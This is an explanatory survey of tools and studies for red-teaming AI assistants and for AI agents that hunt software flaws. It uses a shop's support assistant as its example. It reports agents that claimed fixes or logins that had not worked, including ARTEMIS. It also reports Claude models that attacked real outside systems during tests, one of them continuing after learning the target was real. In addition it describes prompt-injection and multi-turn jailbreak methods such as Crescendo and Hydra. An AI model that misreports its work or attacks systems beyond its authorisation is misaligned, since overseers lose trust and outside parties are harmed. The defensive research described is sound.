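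Webster's *Promptfoo vs Garak* likens Promptfoo to a fuzzer that understands language and presents garak as a way to check for known exploits. Webster has a product to sell, but the contrast is fair. The shop could sensibly run garak when it changes the underlying model and Promptfoo when it changes what the assistant can do.

### Attackers that hold a conversation

With PyRIT, a user can state an objective, such as obtaining the second test customer's order, and have an attacker model pursue it. The attacker model writes a message and the target replies. The evaluator checks whether the objective has been reached and, if not, decides whether to continue. If the attack continues, the attacker model writes its next message based on the reply. One well-known method, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates. Another, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, develops several lines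 of attack at once and drops the unpromising ones.

Promptfoo also has conversational methods. One of them, Hydra, can withdraw a refused message and try something else, as if the refusal had never happened. Promptfoo's *Hydra Multi-turn Strategy* explains that this works only when the tool resends the whole conversation at every turn. If the application stores the conversation itself, as a shop's assistant probably would, Hydra can't withdraw messages. A real customer can't withdraw messages either, short of opening a new chat, so testing with resent conversations may make the assistant look weaker than it is.

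An attacker can also carry information from one attempt to the next. Promptfoo (2025) described a system that stored a patient's identification number from an earlier phase and used it to query a different part of a medical application. In the shop, an attacker could use an order number revealed in one conversation to start another.

Tests that use only single-message attacks can give a badly wrong picture of how a model behaves over a conversation. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, tested 15 models both ways. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% with conversations for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. But it fell by almost 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. Since attacks don't always succeed more often over a conversation, a team that has the resources for both kinds of test should run both.

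The table compares how many model calls each method needs. The last two rows cover only the shop's rule about orders. Their counts are based on Promptfoo's default of five tests and Hydra's default of ten turns, assuming each turn takes one call to each model.

| Method | Calls to attacker model | Calls to target | Calls to evaluator model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 library prompts, sent once each, with word-matching evaluators | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
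| Five attacks written from a description | 1 or a few | 5 | 5 |
| Five conversations of ten turns | up to 50 | up to 50 | up to 50 |

The count understates the cost of conversations. If the tool resends the full transcript each turn, the target reads at least 55 messages over ten turns instead of ten, and users usually pay by the amount of text. Withdrawn messages add to the cost. Promptfoo's *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy* recommends running such methods on fewer tests or with a cheaper model. Scripted conversations are also cheaper because they need no attacker model. According to Strands Agents' *Attack strategies*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building AI agents, the adaptive methods have more options against a target that remembers earlier turns or operates other software.

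Even a persistent conversational attacker may miss the help pages, because it normally works through the chat window. One scenario in the GreyZone benchmark covers a similar route. An outside seller who can post a product review tries to make an online shop's AI customer assistant e-mail them a customer's account and order details. The attack counts as a success only if the outgoing e-mail contains real customer data.

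GreyZone has 46 such scenarios in ten independently developed applications. Zhou and colleagues built it to test the red-teaming tools, because a clean result may mean either that the assistant resisted the attack or that the tool never delivered a good one. Their first trials ran only Promptfoo, on two of the ten applications, so they don't yet show which tool a shop should choose.

There are now so many attack methods that choosing among them is a task in itself. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an AI agent that takes a goal in plain language, then selects and combines attacks from more than 45 methods and 450 ways of rewriting a prompt. They report a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout model without writing any code by hand, and say the agent cut weeks of work to hours. All three work for Dreadnode, which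 makes the agent. Their test used general harms, such as requests for ransomware guides, so it doesn't show how well the agent would choose attacks against a shop's application.

### Ready-made tests and tests that users write

A ready-made test set gives everyone the same prompts and the same definition of success, so developers can use it to compare two models, or one model before and after an update. HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, is one example, and Promptfoo can run it. Inspect is mainly a framework for running tests, so the user has to write or borrow the cases, the steps for carrying them out and an evaluator before learning anything about an application.

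GreyZone's definition of a scenario is a useful guide to writing a good test for the shop. The developer needs a starting state (two customers, each with an order), a rule (neither may learn about the other's order) and an objective for the attacker (obtain the second customer's address). The test must also limit what the attacker may do, perhaps to chatting as the first customer or editing one help page. Finally, it needs a check on what left the system. To do this in code, the developer can plant an invented address in the second order and search every reply and outgoing e-mail for it.

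A test like this checks the owner's fear more directly than anything in a library, but it covers only fears that someone thought of. In practice the two kinds of tool overlap, since garak accepts new probes and Promptfoo accepts both ready-made sets and custom rules. Successful attacks from any source are worth saving and running again after each change to the assistant. Even then, a pass is "evidence, not a guarantee", according to Strands Agents' *Red teaming*.

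### Automated and manual attack

The largest comparison of people with automated attacks comes from Crucible, a free site run by Dreadnode where visitors try to break into AI systems. Many of its challenges involve getting a chatbot to reveal a secret, so success is easy to verify. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, made between February 2024 and March 2025. They classified sessions as manual or automated by their timing, volume and content, partly with the help of language models. Users who had used any automation eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they took on, compared with 47.6% for users who worked only by hand.

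This does not show that software attacks better than people do. Only 347 pairings of a user with a challenge, about 5% of the total, involved automation, and in 187 of these the user had also worked by hand. Users solved the challenge in 63.1% of the mixed cases and 76.9% of the purely automated ones. People who can write a script to attack a chatbot are probably more skilled and more determined than the average visitor. Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, against 8.0 for manual ones, so many of the manual failures may be people who gave up. However, people have most reason to automate the hardest challenges, which would lower the success rate for automation.

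Two of the successful attacks show how automated and human methods differ. In one challenge, a chatbot had access to a database with a table it was supposed to keep hidden, much like the shop's assistant and its orders. An automated session got the contents on its 614th attempt, after hundreds of small changes in wording that almost no one would have the patience to try by hand. In another challenge, a person succeeded in twelve messages by disguising the request as a game.

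Manual users did better on five of the 30 challenges, but so few people automated those five that the differences mean little. Mulla and colleagues report that successful manual attacks were typically 5.2 times faster, but the median times they give, 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, imply a ratio of nearly eight, and they contradict themselves about which challenges favour which approach. They also acknowledge the problem that people don't write scripts for puzzles they can solve in two minutes.

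Automated attackers have improved a lot since then. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model to attack other models. The attacker earned a reward for each valid success, and a varied group of defending models earned rewards for resisting attacks while still finishing their work, so each side had to keep up with the other. In the prompt-injection training, the attacker could alter only a limited part of what the defender read, such as one search result. Planting malicious instructions in one of the shop's help pages would be the same kind of attack.

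OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest. The general model GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human contestants when limited to a single attack, and did better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either GPT-5.5 or the contestants. The comparison was not independent, but the scenarios came from outside OpenAI and differed from those used to train GPT-Red. The GPT-5.5 result may matter more to ordinary developers, because it suggests that a general model that can test and revise its attacks can already do much of what contestants do, if its safeguards let it write attacks.

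Comparisons between human attackers and automated tools depend heavily on how human successes are counted. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compares a human contest with an automated search on 29 shared scenarios, and counts the humans as successful if any participant broke the target. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a crowd of attackers could do, but the shop would hire one or two testers, who would do worse than the crowd.

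Hiring experts to write attacks is expensive. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, seven experts spent 144 hours writing attacks, at a cost of about $20,000. Of their 2,894 attacks, 386 worked on at least one model, or about $52 for each success. A small shop is unlikely to spend that much on testing its support assistant, so its realistic choice is often between an automated test and no test.

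People are still better than automated tools at working out what to attack. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a comparison of the instructions given to human testers and to AI agents, finds that people can turn a description of the context into a strategy, while agents need the methods of attack spelled out. Agents, however, can work through any interface. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) describes several human methods that did not emerge naturally from automated attacks, such as spreading a request over several turns or putting it in the past tense. But people often miss the unnatural strings of text that automated search finds.

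Tool makers soon automate the attacks that people invent. garak now has probes that vary the tense of a request, and Crescendo automates gradual escalation. A developer who runs either can use an earlier tester's idea without having to think of it, but someone still has to invent new attacks.

People and automated tools may work better together than either does alone. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 professionals an interface in which they described an imaginary attacker and a model rewrote prompts to suit that character. All of them were surprised by some of the results, and several used unrealistic suggestions as a starting point for their own prompts. Editing prompts by hand remained their most common activity. The participants were trying to get harmful or biased replies, not leaked data, and there were too few of them to measure how much they improved.

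The shop's staff could contribute in a similar way. They know, for example, that a gift order has one customer's name on the bill and another's on the parcel, so it is not always clear what counts as "another customer's order". An attacker model will test that case only if someone includes it in the description or the model happens to generate it.

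## How an AI agent searches software for flaws

The shop's assistant depends on a lot of ordinary software, such as the code that looks up orders and the program that resizes photos customers send with a complaint. An attacker who finds a flaw there doesn't need to trick the language model. An AI agent can look for such flaws by reading the code, running it and attacking it. The scanning services that OpenAI and Anthropic sell work roughly this way.

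### One scan, step by step

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent as it searches GraphicsMagick, an open-source program that a shop might use to resize photos. The study tested agents on 139 open-source projects, and the median test case had 1,811 files and 613,227 lines of code, far more than a model can read at once. So the agent starts by listing the files, searching them for promising names and reading only the lines around each match. This method helps agents find and fix flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10.6% of cases inside Claude Code, which searches this way, and in 5.4% inside OpenHands, an agent framework that loads whole files.

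In GraphicsMagick, the search led to a function that reads MNG files, an animated image format related to PNG. The code appeared to let a malformed image make the program run past the end of the memory set aside for it. The agent had only a suspicion at this point, where a static scanner would stop and print a warning. Anthropic (2026) calls each distinct suspicion or crash a candidate until someone has triaged it.

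An agent can do more if it has a copy of the program that it can safely break. This is usually a container, a sealed environment that holds the program and everything it needs to run. Building one can be difficult. When Shi and colleagues prepared their test cases from past flaws, an agent had to build each project and run its tests. Of the roughly 1,200 flaws that reached this stage, about 800 passed. Most of the others were dropped because the agent could not fix compilation errors, could not find the tests, or drastically changed the build scripts. The researchers also built each copy with sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory.

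The agent then writes an input that should trigger the flaw, runs the program on it, reads the output and adjusts the input. For GraphicsMagick, it took 23 steps to produce a tiny malformed image that crashed the program. Across all the test cases, the median triggering input is 523 bytes long.

Several crashes may have the same cause, so the next step is to remove duplicates. In *CyberGym*, an earlier benchmark from the same group, Wang, Shi and colleagues found that 35 of their agents' inputs still crashed the latest version of a program. After removing duplicates and analysing the rest, they identified ten previously unknown flaws, which had been in the code for an average of 969 days. Duplicates are harder to spot when one part of the scan reports a suspicious line and another reports a working attack that goes through it. *Agentic Security* recommends giving each flaw an identifier when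 it is first found, but the agents kept inventing new identifiers. Comparing digital fingerprints of the findings helped but did not solve the problem.

The agent's report should give the developer the flaw's location, the input that triggers it and the program's output. Ordinary code does some of the reporting better than a model. Two customers of Inspectra, the scanner built by the team behind *Agentic Security*, ran the same scan twice on unchanged code and got different numbers of findings, because a model's choices vary by chance. In response, the team merges and sorts findings by fixed rules and takes severity from a lookup table, which at least makes two reports easier to compare.

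Finally the agent edits the code and runs everything again. A fix passes if the malformed image no longer crashes the program and the project's own tests still succeed. The median human-written fix in CyberGym-E2E changed seven lines of one file, so many fixes are small enough for an agent to write. But a small fraction of the agents' fixes only blocked the crash where it occurred and left the underlying mistake in place. Some agents also claimed success without checking the fix. Shi and colleagues therefore ran the final checks outside the agent's control and advise treating each fix as a candidate for human review.

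### Why a working exploit is easier to use than a warning

A developer who receives only a warning has to find out whether the flaw is real, usually by reproducing the attack. A working exploit shows immediately that the flaw is real and gives some idea of what an attacker would gain. The developer can run it before and after the repair, then keep it as a test in case somebody reintroduces the mistake.

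Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting tools are getting uncomfortably good* (2026) compared tools that only suggest flaws with tools that also attack them in a lab. BugTrace-AI pointed out likely flaws and suggested an input to try. A scan cost a few dollars, and most of the leads were solid. Shannon got past a login, extracted data and provided screenshots and logs as evidence, at $8 to $10 a run. The extra few dollars are worth paying if they save a developer an hour of checking. BugTrace-AI is still the safer choice near a live system, because it doesn't carry out attacks.

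Professionals spend a lot of time checking findings too. *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), a survey by Pentest-Tools.com, included 147 practitioners who had used AI to generate findings. About 88% of them had met findings that needed significant manual checking, and 26.5% said more than a quarter of their findings did. The company sells tools for this work, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

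An agent can reproduce a flaw only if something shows that the attack worked. Memory errors crash the program, which is why CyberGym-E2E consists entirely of them. If the shop's order page shows one customer another customer's order, nothing crashes and the page looks normal. The agent would need something to check against, such as the planted address described earlier. Shannon also ignored flaws in business logic, so a list of proven exploits is not a complete list of flaws.

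An agent can also mistake a failed action for a successful one. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) summarises a review of 111 studies in which agents repeatedly took plausible-looking output as a sign that an action had worked. The reviewers warn against letting the model that carries out an action also decide whether it succeeded.

### What the agent forgets during a long scan

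*Agentic Security* begins with a scan report that contradicted itself and described files the agent had never opened. The scan had not crashed, but the agent had run out of context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and its early evidence had dropped out. The model could not detect the loss because it cannot distinguish evidence that has dropped out from evidence that never existed.

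The paper estimates how soon the agent's early records no longer fit in its context window. It assumes a window of 200,000 tokens (word fragments), of which instructions and tool descriptions take up 12,000, leaving 188,000. Each phase of the scan, such as exploring the application or testing one class of flaw, adds about 28,000 tokens of tool output and reasoning. The remaining space holds 6.7 phases, so the record of the first phase no longer fits by the seventh. On the same assumptions, a window of a million tokens would last for 35 phases. But a larger application produces more output per phase, and the Inspectra team found that bigger windows helped much less than they expected.

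Short summaries help more. Each phase gets its own short-lived agent, which saves the full evidence to files and returns a summary of at most 1,500 tokens, so the 188,000 tokens hold 125 summaries, about 19 times as many phases as before. These figures are predictions from a simple model, not measurements. The model assumes that the oldest text drops out first, but language models often recall text poorly well before the window is full, so real scans may start to lose evidence sooner.

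Summaries also lose detail. An agent that can't fit a large code base into one context window reads it in batches and carries a summary from each batch to the next. If each handover keeps 85% of the facts, about 52% of the first batch's facts are left by the fifth (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). Anything the scan must not lose, such as test login details, should go in a file that the agent rereads word for word.

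Measured results fit this picture, though they don't test the arithmetic. In the studies Markovic summarises, agents often handled single stages of an attack well but lost track of passwords, sessions and network routes between stages, and in one benchmark their success rate over a whole attack was 31%. When an agent failed, Shi and colleagues let it try again with a fresh context window, a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of the failure. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2%. The explanation probably helped more than the fresh window, since agents that retried without the explanation mostly failed again.

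### Keeping the agent within its limits

An agent testing the shop's software must not attack the company that processes its payments, even if it finds a password for that company's servers. *Agentic Security* gives three reasons why writing "only test the shop's own servers" in the prompt is an unreliable safeguard: a model's choices vary by chance, an instruction can lose influence as the context window fills up, and the material being scanned may contain instructions of its own. For example, somebody could leave a comment in the code telling any AI agent that reads it to test another address, which would be a prompt injection against the red-teaming tool.

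An ordinary program can sit between the model and its tools. The model proposes an action and a target, and the program checks the target against a list that the owner has approved. It refuses any request with a target that is not on the list, including a second target hidden in the request's settings, and it keeps a log. An attacker who gains complete control of the model can still only propose actions, and the program will refuse those outside the list. The same program can enforce time limits. One Inspectra scan that normally finished within an hour took six hours because nobody had set a limit for one of its tools.

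This protection fails if the owner approves the wrong address or the agent finds a connection that bypasses the check. It also doesn't determine what the agent may do on an approved machine. The reviewers in Markovic's account want a record of where each discovered password came from, who owns it and where the agent may try it. They also want tools to undo every change an agent makes to files, permissions and settings.

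In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. One model recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's and the network allowed the connection.

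Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. It also found that instructions have some effect. When it replayed parts of that incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But when Anthropic made it clearer to a different model that the target was real, that model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. An owner can't tell in advance how a given model will respond. As the incidents show, a technical barrier can easily be missing without anyone noticing, so it is worth trying to reach an outside website from the isolated copy before the agent starts.

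### Scores on known flaws

CyberGym, the best-known measure of progress, contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz. An agent receives a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw in that code but not in the repaired version. At the benchmark's release in June 2025, even the best combinations of agent and model succeeded about 20% of the time, according to the *CyberGym* paper. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, against 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechSpot.

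depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by a security company, notes that several companies now claim more than 90%. It argues that differences at the top mean little, because some of the remaining failures come from inconsistencies in the benchmark. More importantly for a developer, the description already reveals that there is a flaw and roughly what it is. A high score shows that an agent can reproduce a reported flaw, which is useful for triage, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can find a new one.

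CyberGym-E2E tests AI agents on 920 past flaws. The agent gets only the code and a working copy of the program, with a budget of $10 and 90 minutes per flaw. GPT-5.4 found, reproduced and fixed the flaw in 65.9% of cases. When Shi and colleagues supplied the triggering input, it fixed 87.1%, so finding the flaw was the harder part. Removing the $10 limit raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 37.9% to 62.6%. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

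An agent gets credit in this test for finding and fixing any real flaw. GPT-5.4 fixed the particular flaw the benchmark was built around in only 22.2% of cases, so a scan that ends with one good repair may well leave others undiscovered. The models could also have seen these old flaws in training. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well on flaws published before and after its training data ended (19.4% and 18.8%), but GPT-5.2 dropped from 21.7% to 13.0%. That drop could be chance but is too large to dismiss.

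The US defence research agency DARPA tested whole systems rather than models in its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built software to find and repair flaws automatically. The finalists later released their systems as open source. Ganglani (2026), in *AI Pentesting Agents*, credits the competition's systems with finding 18 real flaws. This shows that automated systems can find flaws nobody planted, but without the number of false reports, it is hard to tell how much checking a developer would have to do.

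### Agents against professional testers

AI agents have a clear advantage over most people in hacking contests. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes a 72-hour competition between 958 human teams and 120 teams of AI agents under human supervision. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI team. Unlike a real network, a contest challenge is certain to have a solution.

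*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professionals and several agents on the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and was asked to work for at least ten hours. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises the search and hands tasks to others. A separate triage step tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. The score rewarded severe flaws and technically difficult attacks.

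| Tester | Place | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-placed professional | 13 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

GPT-5 came seventh, eleventh or fifteenth depending on the software around it. That software matters less on prepared challenges. ARTEMIS did no better than a simpler agent on a standard set, and in *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) the coding agent Codex solved fewer challenges, at higher cost, when the researchers gave it special security instructions. Good results in a lab may not carry over to real networks. Incalmo, a research system, reached its targets in 37 of 40 practice networks in the review Markovic describes,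 but it stalled early on the university's network and found nothing.

ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It had misread the server's reply, "200 OK", the standard code for a successful request. A person would have seen the login page on the screen at once. ARTEMIS also missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found, because exploiting it meant using a graphical interface. But it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers would not load its page. When the researchers retested it on four of the flaws it had missed, it found all four once it had enough hints, which suggests that it has more trouble noticing flaws than exploiting them.

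The cheaper ARTEMIS run cost $18 an hour, but it came seventh, and five of its eleven findings were invalid. The run that came second cost $59 an hour, about what an average American penetration tester earns. Over the ten hours that counted, that run cost roughly $66 per valid finding, compared with about $290 for the professionals, who were paid a flat fee. The $66 does not include the cost of the researcher who watched every run, ready to stop it, or the university staff who monitored the network.

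The study was small and shorter than a typical penetration test, which lasts one or two weeks. The university's staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. The study used models from 2025, so current agents would probably do better, but people would still have to supervise them.

An agent is likely to cost developers the most when it finds nothing. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $0.44 per challenge it solved and $3.47 per challenge it failed, mostly because it kept searching after it had run out of promising leads. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports costs of $2.68 to $3.63 per confirmed finding for agents working within a structured program, and $8.26 for a model prompted directly. That test used a practice network full of deliberate flaws, so each finding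 would cost more on a well-maintained system, where there are far fewer to find.

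## Getting a tool to a first useful run

Most of these tools take a few minutes to install, but getting useful results takes longer. The developer has to choose a tool that suits the question, connect it to the target, get it past the login page, make sure the test is legal, pay for the run and keep the set-up working afterwards. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a report with no findings, which is easy to misread as a sign that the target is secure.

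### Choosing a tool

Of the 23 tools that CSET surveyed, 18 run tests directly. These range from tools with fixed tests, such as garak, which are convenient but hard to change, to flexible frameworks, such as Inspect, which leave more of the work to the user.

The interface determines who can use a tool. A graphical interface lets people who don't program run small tests and read the replies, but it handles large amounts of data poorly. A command-line tool runs large tests quickly and needs slightly more technical knowledge, but its plain text output becomes hard to follow after a few dozen prompts. A programming library gives the most control because a team can build its own tests and displays around it, but someone has to write and maintain that code. Teams without programmers are therefore limited to ready-made interfaces and the attacks the makers thought of, even if they choose a flexible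 framework.

Those attacks reflect a threat model, a set of assumptions about who might cause harm, how, and to whom. In CSET's example of an office assistant that can send e-mail, a tool that uses prompt injection can show whether an outsider could get the assistant to leak company data. It reveals little about whether the assistant might destroy the company's systems while carrying out an honest employee's request. Similarly, the shop's assistant might show an order to a stranger, or it might cancel the wrong order for a customer who only wanted to change an address. A prompt-injection test would probably miss the second problem.

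CSET also lists questions to ask before choosing a tool, including some that newcomers could easily overlook. One is whether the tool sends sensitive data through an outside service. Another is whether it saves every prompt and reply or only a summary. An attack success rate is convenient for comparing two runs, but you can't check a figure that looks wrong without the full record. A third is whether anyone still maintains the tool, since many tools have no active developer.

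### Four kinds of effort

The shop's developer may want the tests to run every night with nobody watching. The Inspectra team's *Agentic Security*, from August 2026, includes a "friction index" for this situation, which scores ten tools from 0 to 4 on four kinds of effort. Engineering effort is making the tool run under an AI agent's control, which programmers do once. Organisational effort is getting credentials and approvals, which a testing company repeats for each customer. Legal effort is getting permission for each test. Maintenance effort is the ongoing work of keeping up with new versions.

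The index is a weighted sum of the four scores, with weights that add up to one. The weights are equal in the table, so the last column is the average.

| Tool | What it does | Engineering | Organisational | Legal | Maintenance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | Finds passwords and keys left in code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Semgrep | Scans code without running it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
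| Playwright | Operates a web browser | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| sqlmap | Attacks databases through web forms | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Temporal | Keeps long jobs going after a failure | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Promptfoo | Attacks AI applications | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| ZAP | Attacks running web applications | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Nmap | Finds machines and services on a network | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.00 |
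| Prowler | Checks the settings of a cloud account | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| PyRIT | Attacks AI applications | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |

Nmap, Prowler and PyRIT have the same index for different reasons. Nmap is easy to run, but scanning a network without permission can bring legal trouble. Prowler also takes one command, but getting the read-only credentials it needs can take weeks in a company with strict access rules. Read-only access to a cloud account usually combines several permissions, and administrators rarely get the combination right the first time. PyRIT needs programmers to get it running.

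The scores are the Inspectra team's own judgement, and the team expects other people using the same method to reach different values. A score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much effort as a 2, so the averages are only a rough guide. They also depend on the weights. A developer testing their own application on their own machines, who needs nobody's approval, might count only engineering and maintenance. Nmap and Prowler would then average 1.0, Promptfoo 1.5, ZAP 3.0 and PyRIT 3.5.

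For the shop's assistant, the realistic choice is between Promptfoo and PyRIT. Promptfoo is easier to connect and keep up to date. Its organisational score of 3 apparently reflects the monthly cap on free probes and the question of OpenAI's ownership, both of which a company may want to discuss before approving it. PyRIT needs no such approval, but it needs a programmer to connect it and repair the connection when a new version breaks it. A freelancer would probably find Promptfoo easier, while a larger firm with its own engineers and a slow purchasing department might reasonably prefer PyRIT.

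### Whether PyRIT's new version changes its score

PyRIT's maintenance score of 4 was already going out of date when the Inspectra team published it. The team's notes cover releases up to 0.14, when PyRIT was still officially in alpha and its code for storing conversations and for evaluators changed between minor releases. For most of the project, the team could also run its software only on Python 3.12.

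Microsoft had made smaller changes like this before. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrit* records a release that stopped installing the Jupyter notebook software by default, so people who worked in notebooks had to install PyRIT differently. Microsoft's *PyRIT GUI (CoPyRIT)* then stated that version 0.13 would remove an older graphical interface.

PyRIT 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026 and 1.1.0 on 4 September, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake. Version 1.0.0 renamed central concepts, removed the code that had kept older scripts working, and moved stored conversations to a new format. Microsoft published migration instructions, but teams with an existing set-up still had extra work to do at least once.

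New PyRIT users may face less upkeep. Microsoft's *Releasing PyRIT to PyPI* commits the project to semantic versioning, so from version 1.0 onwards, a change that breaks existing code should wait for version 2.0. If Microsoft keeps to this, a maintenance score of 2 or 3 seems fairer than 4. That would put PyRIT's index at 1.50 or 1.75, slightly better than Promptfoo's or level with it. The new series is less than five months old, so it is too early to be sure. Rubinlake recommends only a trial for the same reason, though it is a consultancy that sells help with adopting such tools.

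The package page for Microsoft's *PyRIT*, which had reached version 1.2.1 by early December 2026, lists a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a Python framework. A first-time user can start with the scanner or the graphical interface. The engineering score probably shouldn't change much, though, because the index measures the work of running a tool unattended, and a graphical interface doesn't help with that.

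Tools that depend on a hosted language model need another kind of upkeep, because the model can change or disappear. *Agentic Security* calculates that if the eighteen-day suspension of Anthropic's models in 2026 happened every year, a tool that relied on one such provider would be available 95.1% of the time. With two providers whose interruptions were unrelated, the figure would be about 99.76%, although one government order could easily affect both. The paper also advises users to name a dated version of a model instead of "the latest", and to run a few standard requests at the start of each test. These requests show whether the attacker model has begun to refuse work it did last week, which users could otherwise mistake for the target becoming safer.

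### Connecting the tool and logging in

Running a first PyRIT scan takes more than installing the package. In May 2026, the instructions on the website of Microsoft's *PyRIT* had users install the program and then create a file containing the access keys for the AI services involved. The full scanner also needed a configuration file that loaded the targets, evaluators and sets of prompts. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* adds that every scan needs a target and a scenario, which bundles attacks with prompts and an evaluator. So the user has to decide what to test before running a scan.

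Ordinary web scanners often fail at the login page. ZAP, the best-known open-source scanner, is free and easy to start, and it explores a website by following its links. A newcomer who scans the shop may get a report that covers the home page and product pages but not orders or accounts, because ZAP never logged in. To log in, it needs settings for which part of the site to treat as one application, how users log in, how the site keeps them logged in, how to tell whether the login worked, and which account to use. If one of these settings is wrong, ZAP continues as a logged-out visitor while its traffic looks normal. This is the main reason ZAP has the highest engineering score in the table.

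ZAP's makers designed it for a person who logs in once and then lets the scanner run. Its newer explorer can replay a recorded login, but someone has to record it first, and a change to the shop's login system may break the recording. The Inspectra team found it more reliable to have a program such as Playwright operate a real browser, log in with a test account and collect the addresses of the pages it reaches, then pass them to the scanner or to a narrower tool such as sqlmap. Neither method works if the site sends a login code to the customer's phone. The shop would have to turn that step off for its test accounts, ideally on a separate copy of the site.

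Uploading too many files can also slow a first run. Some Inspectra customers uploaded their project with all the outside libraries it used, and the scan started working through tens of thousands of files the customers hadn't written. The team fixed this by skipping well-known library folders by name and telling users about it. This keeps the first run short, but those libraries then need a separate check for flaws.

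The results also need protection because PyRIT saves its conversations, which may contain harmful text and any customer data that an attack extracted. Rubinlake recommends keeping these records and the access keys in an isolated environment with restricted access. Otherwise, customer addresses that the shop's assistant leaked during a test could remain on the developer's laptop.

### Permission to test

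Permission is part of the definition of red teaming, and it matters legally. *Agentic Security* requires written authorisation that names the target for every technique it describes. Nmap has a legal score of 4 because in many countries the owner of a machine can take legal action over a port scan done without permission, even though the scan only sends data to the machine to see which services answer.

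An online shop's owner can allow tests of the shop's own code, but the website probably runs on rented servers and relies on other companies to take payments and send e-mail. Scanning machines that a customer doesn't wholly own can count as unauthorised access even if the customer ordered the test. The Inspectra team therefore left Nmap out of its default scan and runs it only when a customer opts in and signs a document listing what it may scan.

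In the instructions for a fuzzing assignment, Virginia Tech encourages students to take part in bug bounties but warns them of civil liability and criminal prosecution, and tells them to follow the programme's rules and get explicit permission where they need it. Developers can avoid most of these problems by testing a copy of the application on their own computer, provided that the copy can't reach anyone else's systems.

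A test of the shop's AI assistant sends hostile prompts to a model that another company runs, and the attacker model may belong to a third company. The developer should read both companies' terms before starting, as they can change quickly. In mid-2026 Anthropic's safeguards for Fable placed penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties among the high-risk uses that it would block until it had better ways to identify authorised users. *Agentic Security* suggests recording, for every scan, which version of the provider's policy applied and who gave permission. The developer can then produce that record if a provider suspends the account or a client disputes the test.

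Some companies make a safe-harbour promise not to take legal action against people who test their products in good faith and follow published rules. Outside researchers need this most, because they have no contract with the company. The promise binds only that company, so it gives no protection against the hosting firm, a customer whose data the test exposed, or a public prosecutor. It also doesn't switch off a model's safeguards, so a tester it protects may still get refusals. For the shop's developer, who wants to test the shop's own application, a safe harbour adds little to the owner's written permission and the provider's ordinary terms.

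### What a run costs

Most of the tools in the table are free, at least in a basic edition, but users still pay for computing, storage and, above all, language models. *Agentic Security* estimates that hosting a complete system like Inspectra, with its database and several tools in separate containers, would cost at least $280 a month, not counting the language models. A developer who runs one tool on a laptop avoids that hosting cost.

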